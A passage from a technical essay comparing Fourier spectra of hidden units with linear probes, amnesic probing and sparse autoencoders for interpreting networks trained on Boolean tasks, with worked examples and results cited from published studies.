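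When x₂ varies again at test time, each of these substitutions causes two errors, a missing term and a spurious one of the same size. Half the sum of the squared errors equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing x₂, which is the influence of x₂. In the example, the error is ½. Splitting each coefficient evenly between the two candidate terms would fit the training data equally well and give an error of ¼. The match with influence therefore depends on the low-degree bias, which experiments can test for.

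They tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers, a 12-layer transformer and a 12-layer MLP-Mixer, which has fully connected layers where a transformer has attention. On 20-bit inputs with a four-bit pointer, the average errors over 20 runs were:

| Window function | Influence of the frozen bit | Fully connected | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 bits | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
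| Parity of 3 bits | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

Influence predicted the errors of the first two architectures well, but the MLP-Mixer's were nearly twice as large. On a 14-bit staircase, the fully connected network's error stayed close to the prediction, while the transformer's and the MLP-Mixer's were higher. The output's coefficients agreed with this explanation. The fully connected network had near-zero coefficients on terms containing the frozen bit, while the MLP-Mixer split some coefficients between the two candidate terms.

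Even a linear model does not always have a low-degree bias. Suppose we train wx₁ + b on the target x₁, using only examples where x₁ is +1. The gradients for w and b are identical, so if both start at zero, both end at ½. The error is ¼, although the influence of x₁ is 1. In experiments with linear networks, Abbe and colleagues found that greater depth or smaller initial weights brought the error closer to the influence.

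The same argument applies to first-layer hidden units. While x₂ stays at +1, plain gradient descent changes a unit's weight on x₂ and its bias by the same amount. The unit can therefore become more sensitive to x₂ even if later layers cancel the effect and the output doesn't depend on x₂. The published measurements cover only the output, so they don't show how often this happens.

### When would low-degree bias recover hidden variables?

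Zhang and colleagues assume a low-degree bias and ask when it would lead a network to recover the hidden variables behind its data. Suppose three variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ generate the observed bits, with z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂ and z₃ = x₁x₂x₃. A network can compute each answer directly from x, or it can compute z first and then compute every answer from z. The theory assumes that training picks the option with the smaller total degree, which is the sum of the maximum degrees of all the functions the network computes.

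If the only task is to output z₃, the direct route has degree 3, while the route through z has a total degree of 7, with 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the hidden variables and 1 for the answer. With three more tasks, z₃ + z₁, z₃ + z₂ and z₃ + z₁ + z₂, the direct route has a total degree of 12, or 3 per task, while the shared route has 6 + 4 = 10. The general theorem guarantees that the shared route has the lower total once the combined reduction in the tasks' degrees exceeds the square of the number of hidden variables. Here the reduction is 2 per task, so the guarantee begins at five tasks. The paper proves that if the tasks also tend to have low degree in z, minimising the total degree recovers the hidden variables, up to a simple transformation.

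The pointer experiments support a low-degree bias only for the final output of some architectures. The theorem also requires this bias for the intermediate functions.

The example also shows that degree can be a misleading measure of complexity. A hidden unit that has recovered z₃ perfectly has a mean degree of 3 in the observed bits but 1 in the hidden variables. Someone who could see only the observed bits would find a three-way interaction, even though the unit copies one of the variables that generated the data.

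### Reading an OR of ANDs from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied networks trained on formulas such as "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)". They found that a network typically spreads each AND over several hidden units, which they call its code, and that different codes share units. They call this *feature channel coding*. With bits written as 0 and 1, three units are enough for a small example:

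h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1).

The code for the first AND is {h₁, h₂} and for the second is {h₂, h₃}. If x₁ and x₂ are true and the others false, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so the units sum to 2. If x₁ and x₃ are true instead, only h₂ is 1. An output that is true when the sum exceeds 1.5 is correct on all sixteen inputs, even though h₂ is 1 in both of these cases.

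The influences of the bits on the three units are:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0 | 0.219 | 0.125 |

Bits in the same AND have the same profile across the layer, so comparing profiles identifies the pairs. The full spectrum of h₂ alone could not identify them, because h₂ treats all four bits alike.

The trained network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and a target of eight ANDs, and each variable appeared in exactly one AND. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ used six units, the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ used four, and the two codes shared two units. Units with positive outgoing weights had nearly equal incoming weights on the two variables of an AND. Units with negative outgoing weights tended to have opposite weights on the two variables, so they fired when only one was true and counted as evidence against the formula.

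Adler and colleagues tried to recover the formula from the first-layer weights by pairing each variable with the one whose absolute weights across the units correlated best with its own. This recovered almost every pair once the networks had enough training data to generalise. Influence would probably work about as well, because a bit with a larger absolute weight in a ReLU unit always has at least as much influence on that unit as a bit with a smaller one.

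However, influence measured on uniformly random strings would describe how the units behave on inputs unlike those used in training. The training inputs had two to six true variables, and half of them satisfied the formula. A random string has eight true variables on average and satisfies the formula 90% of the time.

Influence also loses the signs of the Fourier coefficients. The AND of two bits and the unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which fires when both are false, have the same influences. Their single-bit coefficients have opposite signs, so the spectrum distinguishes them. Neither measure includes the outgoing weight, which determines whether the unit counts for or against the formula.

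The signs of the weights affect when these networks fail. In experiments with four-variable ANDs, errors began to appear when the number of ANDs was about equal to the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of units with a positive outgoing weight and positive weights on all four variables of an AND. With 32 variables, 32 hidden units and 32 ANDs, they calculated that there is room for about two such units per AND, and the trained networks had about two. Errors grew once the average number per AND fell below roughly 1.5 to 2. Measuring influence could not reveal this shortage because, with bits written as ±1, reversing the sign of an incoming weight only swaps the two values of that bit and leaves every influence the same.

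### Using influence to build a network

MACCHIATO, introduced in September 2026 by *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, builds a logical circuit first and then converts it into a ReLU network. It repeats four steps:

1. Mark the training examples that the current circuit gets wrong. These marks define a new Boolean function, the residual.
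2. Estimate each bit's influence on the residual and keep the few most influential bits.
3. Use ESPRESSO, an established program for simplifying logic, to fit a small AND/OR formula to the residual on those bits.
4. Combine the formula with the circuit by XOR, which flips the answers that the formula marks as wrong.

Suppose the target is x₁ XOR x₂ XOR (x₃ AND x₄) and each round can use two bits. The bits x₁ and x₂ have influence 1 and the other two have influence ½, so the first round fits x₁ XOR x₂, which is correct on three quarters of inputs. The residual is x₃ AND x₄, which doesn't depend on x₁ or x₂, and the second round fits it exactly.

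Influence is used here only to choose the variables, and the logic program has to find the formula. The influence estimates come from pairs of training examples that differ in a single bit, which are rare when inputs are long. A sample of 10,000 random 20-bit strings contains about 950 such pairs, or 48 per bit, while a sample of 10,000 random 40-bit strings almost certainly contains none.

On random targets that depend on few bits, the resulting networks outperformed conventionally trained ones of the same depth and width in several low-data settings and did worse in others. The method also finished on problems where running ESPRESSO on all the bits at once exceeded a three-hour limit.

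The paper guarantees what small subnetworks compute, but not that each unit has a meaning of its own. For example, an XOR subnetwork can consist of two ReLU units, neither of which computes XOR by itself. Because the correct circuit is known, networks built this way would be a good test of how much of a computation can be recovered from the spectra of individual units.

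## How do spectra compare with linear probes?

Researchers usually look for a computation that several units share with a linear probe. If the input consists of random bits, we can calculate the best possible probe's score exactly from the spectra of the layer's units, without training a probe.

### The best probe, computed from the spectra

For a layer of m hidden units, let c_S be the vector of the m units' coefficients on the set S, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of their activations. Because the parities are orthonormal, Σ is the sum of c_S c_Sᵀ over all non-empty sets S.

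A probe for the parity χ_S predicts it with a weighted sum w·h of the activations plus a constant. The entries of c_S are the covariances between the units and the parity, so the least-squares weights satisfy Σw = c_S, or w = Σ⁻¹c_S. This probe explains the following share of the parity's variance:

R²(S) = c_Sᵀ Σ⁻¹ c_S.

The probe's R² measures how decodable the parity is. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the parity perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. The parity's salience is the share of the layer's variance that it accounts for, |c_S|²/trace Σ, where trace Σ is the sum of the units' variances.

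For a single unit, a parity's share of variance and a linear probe's R² both equal ĥ(S)² divided by the unit's variance, so the unit's normalised spectrum also gives the R² that a probe on that unit alone would get for each parity. With several units, the two measures can differ widely, because a probe can use one unit to cancel an unwanted signal in another, however large that signal is. R² is never smaller than the share of variance, so a parity that accounts for much of the variance can always be decoded at least that well, but one that can be decoded well may account for little of the variance.

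In the three-unit network that computes x₁x₂x₃, the two measures give very different rankings:

| | Coefficients in A, B and C | Share of the layer's variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single bit | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 30.2% | 1/3 |
| Each pair | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.3% | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0, −0.25, 0.25 | 2.3% | 1 |

A single bit is thirteen times as salient as the parity but only a third as decodable. All three units depend only on the sum of the bits, which determines the parity but not the individual bits. The best linear prediction of x₁ is a third of the sum, and its sign matches x₁ on 75% of inputs, which is the highest accuracy any probe of these units could reach, even a nonlinear one.

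The same calculation works for any property z of the input. We replace c_S with the sum of ẑ(S)c_S over all non-empty S and divide the result by the variance of z. In the three-unit network, a probe for x₁ AND x₂ has an R² of 5/9, although each of the three parities in the AND has an R² of 1/3. Predicting the score of a combination therefore requires the vectors c_S, not just the scores of the separate parities.

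### A fixed total

Adding up R² over all the non-empty sets gives

Σ_S c_Sᵀ Σ⁻¹ c_S = trace(Σ⁻¹ Σ_S c_S c_Sᵀ) = trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = m.

If some units are linear combinations of others, Σ has no inverse, but the same argument with a pseudo-inverse gives the number of linearly independent units. In the three-unit network, the parity contributes 1, the single bits contribute a total of 1, and the pairs contribute a total of 1.

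Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units and the input has 20 bits. The R² scores for the 1,048,575 parities then sum to 1,000, so the average is about 0.001 and at most 1,000 parities can be perfectly decodable. As long as the units stay independent, training can only change how this total is distributed among the parities.

The same sum appears in work on reservoir computers, which are fixed dynamical systems with a trained linear readout. Researchers in that field call R² a capacity, and *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity* (2022) defines it as one minus the best linear readout's squared error divided by the size of the target. The inputs are usually sequences of real numbers, so the basis functions are products of polynomials in past inputs instead of parities.

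Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis*, measured the total capacity of a recurrent network of 50 units and found it was close to 50 whenever the feedback between the units was weak enough. Stronger input barely changed this total but moved capacity from linear functions to nonlinear ones. The network's performance on an XOR task rose with the highest degree at which it had any capacity.

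Background noise lowers the total because it is an extra input that the measurement ignores. In a network with binary inputs, leaving some input bits out of the analysis would have the same effect. If the scores over the remaining bits add up to much less than the number of independent units, the layer depends on something the researcher left out.

Sampling error, by contrast, inflates the total, just as it inflates summed squared coefficients. A probe fitted to 1,000 units on 10,000 inputs gets an R² of about 0.1 on those inputs even for a meaningless label. Scoring the probes on fresh inputs avoids the problem.

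### Low variance, full use

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* provides a good test of salience in trained networks. In its first experiment, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to output both the value of one bit and the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly. They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each output explained. For a balanced parity, this measure is exactly |c_S|²/trace Σ. The single bit explained more than 50% of the variance and the parity about 5%, which is the tenfold gap that *Representation biases* describes.

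The network nevertheless used both features. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with one feature flipped the network's answers for that feature but not for the other, except when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the parity answers took a smaller shift than flipping the single-bit answers, as one would expect if the parity takes up less variance. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still identified the single bit perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions.

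A further analysis, covering a range of hard features, comes close to a spectral measurement. The researchers regressed the activations on every pattern of the bits relevant to the hard feature. With four such bits, this is equivalent to summing the variance shares of their 15 non-empty subsets, so it also counts intermediate steps of the computation. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first.

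Ranking parities by their share of variance could put the one this network computes below many that it doesn't use, while ranking them by R² would put it near the top. But R² doesn't measure the size of a signal, so a parity can have an R² of 1 in a direction where the activations hardly vary and a little noise would erase it.

### What does a high probe score prove?

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, which it can only do by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on parts of speech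 minus the accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but far better at memorising. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on recognising individual words.

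*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on a control task with random labels. This made the probe look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective.

For linear probes on random bits, the control score is a property of the layer, and the fixed total lets us calculate it without training any control probes. A random labelling of the input strings is also a function on the cube, and every layer makes such functions decodable to some extent. Averaged over all labellings that put half of the strings in each class, R² is exactly m/(2ⁿ − 1) for m independent units, or about 0.001 with 1,000 units and 20 bits. In the three-unit network it is 3/7, or 0.43, so the average random labelling is more decodable than x₁.

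A good control score doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, though. Suppose a layer only copies x₁ from a long input. A probe for the majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃ will be right 75% of the time, while a probe for random labels will do little better than chance. The majority probe therefore looks selective, even though it relies only on x₁. The spectrum shows this because the layer's only nonzero coefficient is on {x₁}.

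Without a spectrum, researchers have to think of each competing explanation for a probe's score and design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when it is patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but untested explanations remain possible.

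### Untrained networks and blind probes

Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The test used 300 film-review sentences, and a simple probe on the activations could still predict their sentiment better than chance. The paper recommends comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller.

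Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found the same thing on bits, where a linear readout of an untrained network recovered the easy bit with at least 98% accuracy. Even a large parity can be decodable before training, as in Abbe and colleagues' network with a fixed random hidden layer.

Spectra still need to be compared with those of an untrained network. An untrained layer with the same number of independent units has the same total R² as a trained one, so the total is not evidence of learning. Comparing R² set by set can show where training has shifted decodability. In a network trained on a three-bit parity, for example, R² should rise on the target set and fall elsewhere.

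Low scores are hard to interpret too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends partly on how many examples the probe gets, how the activations are arranged, and what fraction of the inputs carry any evidence of the property, so it is not intrinsic to the model.

Suppose a unit equals x₁ when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all +1, and is 0 otherwise. A linear probe for x₁ has an R² of only 1/8, because the unit is active on an eighth of the inputs. The unit's spectrum has equal weight on eight sets, all of which contain x₁, so the influence of x₁ equals the unit's entire variance. The spectrum therefore shows that the probe's score is low because the unit represents x₁ only when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all +1, even though it represents x₁ strongly then.

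In other cases the spectrum misses the same information as the linear probe. If a layer just copies x₁ and x₂, the linear probe's R² and the Fourier coefficients for their XOR are both zero, although a nonlinear probe could compute the XOR perfectly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another form.

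Results also depend on how the probe is trained. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping and the train-test split among the choices that matter. The formula for R² involves none of these, but in practice wide layers still require regularisation or a very large sample, because inverting an estimated Σ magnifies errors in directions where the activations barely vary.

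### Removing a property

None of these scores shows that the network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by deleting the property. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

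A probe detected whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet deleting this property slightly improved BERT's word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%, while deleting part-of-speech tags made it much worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish much about probes in general.

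The method has a problem of its own, which is that it deletes hundreds of directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two methods that remove only one direction per label. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, BERT's word prediction, which starts at 94.1%, fell as follows:

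| Method | Directions removed | After removing the tags | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated probes, new run | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the new run, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used the tags. The two newer methods gave evidence that it did, but the effect appeared much smaller than in the original figures.

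The fixed total explains why deletion has side effects. For a balanced two-valued property, mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of the two classes. For a parity, this direction is c_S. Deleting it reduces the parity's R² to zero and the number of independent units by one, so the total also falls by one. If the parity had an R² of r, the other parities must lose 1 − r between them. Most of the loss therefore falls on the other parities when the deleted one was poorly decodable, and none does when it was perfectly decodable.

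Both cases occur in the three-unit network. Deleting x₁x₂x₃, which has an R² of 1, leaves the scores of the bits and pairs unchanged. Deleting x₁, which has an R² of 1/3, also removes x₂ and x₃, because the layer contains only the sum of the three bits.

Deleting x₁ has no effect on the output, because the readout cancels the single-bit terms. The network does use x₁, since flipping it always flips the output, but by this layer its contribution is contained in the parity. Elazar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for phrase boundaries, which BERT may process in earlier layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a network may have redundant copies of the information or another route to the same answer, so unchanged performance doesn't prove that a property is unused.

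Linear deletion can also leave a property recoverable. Deleting the parity from the three-unit layer leaves the sum of the bits in unit A, and a later nonlinear layer could recompute the parity from that sum. Something like this seems to happen in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal.

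Like probes, the hidden units' spectra don't show on their own whether the network uses a feature. For a linear readout with weights w, the output's coefficient on S is w·c_S, and mean projection changes the output only if this coefficient is non-zero. So if we know the input bits, we can predict the effect of mean projection from the spectra and the weights. If there are nonlinear layers between the hidden units and the output, we have to run the rest of the network.

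An intervention meant to test whether a model uses a feature also has to be measured by its effect on the model's predictions. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise relations such as synonymy and antonymy, then changed the sparse-autoencoder latents with the largest probe weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reliably changed the probe's output. But changing those latents is likely to affect the probe whether or not the model uses them, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's predictions.

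### Choosing between the methods

A researcher can use all four methods below on short strings of random bits, but only the last two apply directly to ordinary text, which has no obvious independent input bits.

| Method | What it requires | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of each unit | Known input bits and the ability to run the network on any string | The weight of every parity in that unit | Properties that only several units together make decodable; use |
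| Spectra combined across a layer | The same, plus the covariance matrix | R² for every parity, and for any other function of the bits | Properties that need a nonlinear readout; use |
| Linear probe | Labels for a chosen property, and suitable controls | A score for that property on any kind of input | Properties nobody labelled; competing explanations nobody tested; use |
| Removing a property | Labels, and the ability to run the rest of the network on altered activations | The change in the output | Redundant copies; nonlinear traces; work done in earlier layers |

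## How do spectra compare with sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions from the activations alone, so unlike probes and spectra, it doesn't need labels or known input bits. But for two balanced random bits, the dictionary that best meets its training objective contains neither bit.

### What the sparsity penalty rewards

An SAE's first layer computes latents z₁, …, zₘ from a layer's activations a, usually with ReLU units. Its second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as

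â = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each dⱼ is a direction of length 1 and b is a constant vector. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard objective is the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of latent activation. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Some newer designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average over a batch.

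Both versions assume *superposition*, meaning that the layer represents more features than it has units, each feature has a direction, and only a few features are active on any one input. If so, an accurate description with few active latents has a good chance of matching the real features.

Two balanced bits don't fit this assumption, since both matter on every input. Suppose a layer stores x₁ along one axis and x₂ along another, so that its activations are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Latents can't be negative, so describing the bits separately takes four of them, one for each value of each bit. Four latents could instead point at the four corners. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly:

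| Dictionary | Active latents | Sum of activations | Variance of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per bit value | 2 | 2 | 100% on one bit |
| One latent per corner | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | a third each on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ |

The corner code's activations add up to 29% less than the other code's. No dictionary of unit-length directions can achieve a smaller sum, because every corner is √2 from the centre and the steps to reach it must add up to at least that distance. Moving the constant b away from the centre only increases the average distance to the corners. A TopK SAE with k = 1 also has to use the corner code, but with k = 2 both codes are equally good.

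The latent for the corner (+1, +1) is √2 times the AND of the two bits. Its coefficients on ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2} are all √2/4, or about 0.35. A linear probe for the XOR, x₁x₂, would have an R² of 0 on the layer but 1 on the four corner latents. The SAE's ReLUs computed the XOR, but a researcher who looked only at the latents could easily conclude that the network did.

A separate latent for "both on" helps much less when the bits are rarely on. Suppose each bit is 0 or 1, and is on with probability p. With one latent per bit, the activations sum to 2p on average. Adding a third latent for "both on" reduces this sum by (2 − √2)p², because it replaces two activations of 1 with one of √2. The reduction is 15% when p is 0.5 but only 0.3% when p is 0.01. If the dictionary has a limited size, the third latent is much better used for another feature. At p = 0.01, the pair latent reduces the sparsity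 penalty by 0.00006λ per input, whereas leaving out a feature of the same frequency adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error.

### Can a sparse latent be a parity?

One test suggested by the corner code is to train a network on a known Boolean target, train an SAE on one of its layers, and compute the spectrum of every latent. A latent's *purity* is the largest share of its variance that falls on a single parity. Purity is 1 for a latent that represents one bit or one parity, and 1/3 for a corner latent. This is a proposal, as no published study seems to have used this measure on SAE latents.

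*WARP-LUTs* (2025) tabulates the spectra of two-input logic gates. Of the fourteen gates that are not constant, six have all their weight on one parity, so their purity is 1. These are the two bits, their negations, XOR and its negation. The other eight are versions of AND and OR, and each has a purity of 1/3.

With more bits, purity runs into a limit set by sparsity itself. Suppose a latent is never negative and is active on a share α of uniformly random inputs. Its coefficient on any parity is at most its mean activation, μ. Because the latent is zero on the remaining inputs, its mean square is at least μ²/α, so its variance is at least μ²(1/α − 1). Dividing the squared coefficient by the variance gives

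purity ≤ α/(1 − α).

A latent with a purity of 1 must be active on at least half of all inputs. One that is active on 1% of inputs has a purity of at most about 0.01, whatever it computes. In an SAE that allows 64 active latents out of 16,384, the average latent is active on at most 0.4% of inputs. On uniform bits, most of its latents would have very low purity because they are rarely active, so their low purity would not be evidence of a defect.

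The test is more useful for small dictionaries and balanced bits, where pure latents are possible but training may not find them. Even then, in a network that computes an OR of ANDs, a latent for one of the two-bit ANDs should have a purity of 1/3, and a latent for a single bit might describe the network less faithfully. Researchers should therefore compare each latent with the steps that the known target suggests, rather than only look for high purity.

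*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) already provides part of the experiment. It trains SAEs on toy activations built from 10, 50 or 100 independent binary features, each on with probability 0.2. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations, so computing every latent's spectrum would take almost no time, although the calculation would have to allow for features being on less than half the time.

### What SAEs recover when the features are known

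The early paper *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported that SAEs could recover the features that generated toy data, but that activations from a small language model looked quite different from that data.

The corner code appeared in a later experiment by Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), described in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used two sets of two features. Every input contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally likely. Their toy network had two hidden dimensions and stored the features of a set in opposite directions, so its activations formed essentially the square described above. They trained five SAEs on these activations. All five strongly favored the combinations, and only one found even a single original feature.

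In the comments on the post, one author agreed with a critic that the combinations were the real features of this first dataset, because the two magnitudes always matched and there were only four kinds of data vector. But the SAEs found the combinations even more cleanly when the magnitudes varied independently. The penalty is still lower for the combinations in that case, though by a smaller margin. If the magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty is about 6% lower for four corner latents than for four single-feature latents.

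When Anders and colleagues made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature, more SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. For this mixture, with all magnitudes equal to 1, the average penalty is now lower for single-feature latents (1.25) than for corner latents (1.41). If an SAE still learns the combinations, the likelier cause is that training got stuck.

What an SAE learns also depends on how many latents are active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this in a toy model with 50 correlated features, about 11 of them active at a time, and found that an SAE with the same number of active latents learned the features exactly. When too few latents were active, the SAE mixed correlated features, much as the corner code merges two bits into one latent. It also learned mixtures when too many were active. Nobody knows the right number for a language model.

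Korznikov and colleagues used a larger problem, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active on each input. They set the SAEs' dictionary size and number of active latents to the correct values. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Its reconstruction still explained about 67% of the activations' variance. With a more realistic spread of frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality is weak evidence of whether a dictionary is right.

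*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark that adds correlations and hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents. The benchmark scores SAEs by F1, which combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of its feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The SAE that reconstructed the activations best was among the worst at identifying features.

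These failures happened on data that satisfy the superposition assumption by construction, so a wrong assumption can't explain them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the SAE designs and their training. The narrow dictionary surely contributes, since it favors merging features. But they chose it deliberately, because language models probably contain more features than any SAE has latents.

### Computing ANDs in superposition

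Sparse inputs also allow a layer to compute far more combinations than it has units. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that does this for Universal AND, a task in which a single layer has to make the AND of every pair of inputs available to a linear readout. *Compressed Computation* (2025) states that this is possible when only a few inputs are on at once. The layer can then reuse the same weights for unrelated pairs.

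A layer can encode many more ANDs than it has units. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, at most three of them on at once, and 10,000 ReLU units, each of which sums a random tenth of the inputs and subtracts 1. There are 499,500 pairs of inputs, about fifty times the number of units, and about 100 units include any given pair. The AND of inputs i and j can be read from the average of the units that include both. If both inputs are on, each of those units is at least 1. If i is on with two inputs other than j, a unit exceeds 0 only if it includes at least one of those two, and the average is about 0.2. A threshold between 0.2 and 1 therefore almost always gives the right answer. Feature channel coding, found in trained networks that compute ORs of ANDs, shares units in a similar way.

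A spectrum computed on uniformly random strings would miss all of this. About half the inputs in such strings are on, so each unit adds up about fifty 1s, the sum almost never falls below 1, and the ReLU has almost no effect. Every unit would have a mean degree of 1 and appear only to count its inputs. An SAE has an advantage here because researchers train it on the activations that actually occur.

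Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, allow the inputs and outputs to be in superposition as well. For d′ pairwise ANDs with at most two inputs on, they construct an exact network with on the order of √d′·log d′ units and prove a nearly matching lower bound. A network can store many more features than it can compute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a sparse representation alone has room for exponentially many features, whereas a network that computes chosen ANDs needs enough parameters to record which ones. An SAE latent that resembles an AND may therefore reflect something the network computes, or the sparsity penalty may have created it. When the target function is known, we can use the weights and the input distribution to tell which, but this is much harder in a language model.

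### How reliable are latents in language models?

If SAEs found a model's true features, different training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting weights. The runs shared 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did.

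The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

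| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million, reconstruction was already very close to the reference. As with the synthetic data, good reconstruction came long before agreement on features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports higher overlap between SAEs. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. These results are compatible with the lower figures because Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size instead of its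 starting weights, and looked for a small SAE's features in larger ones. Their theory predicts that a small SAE will learn the most common features.

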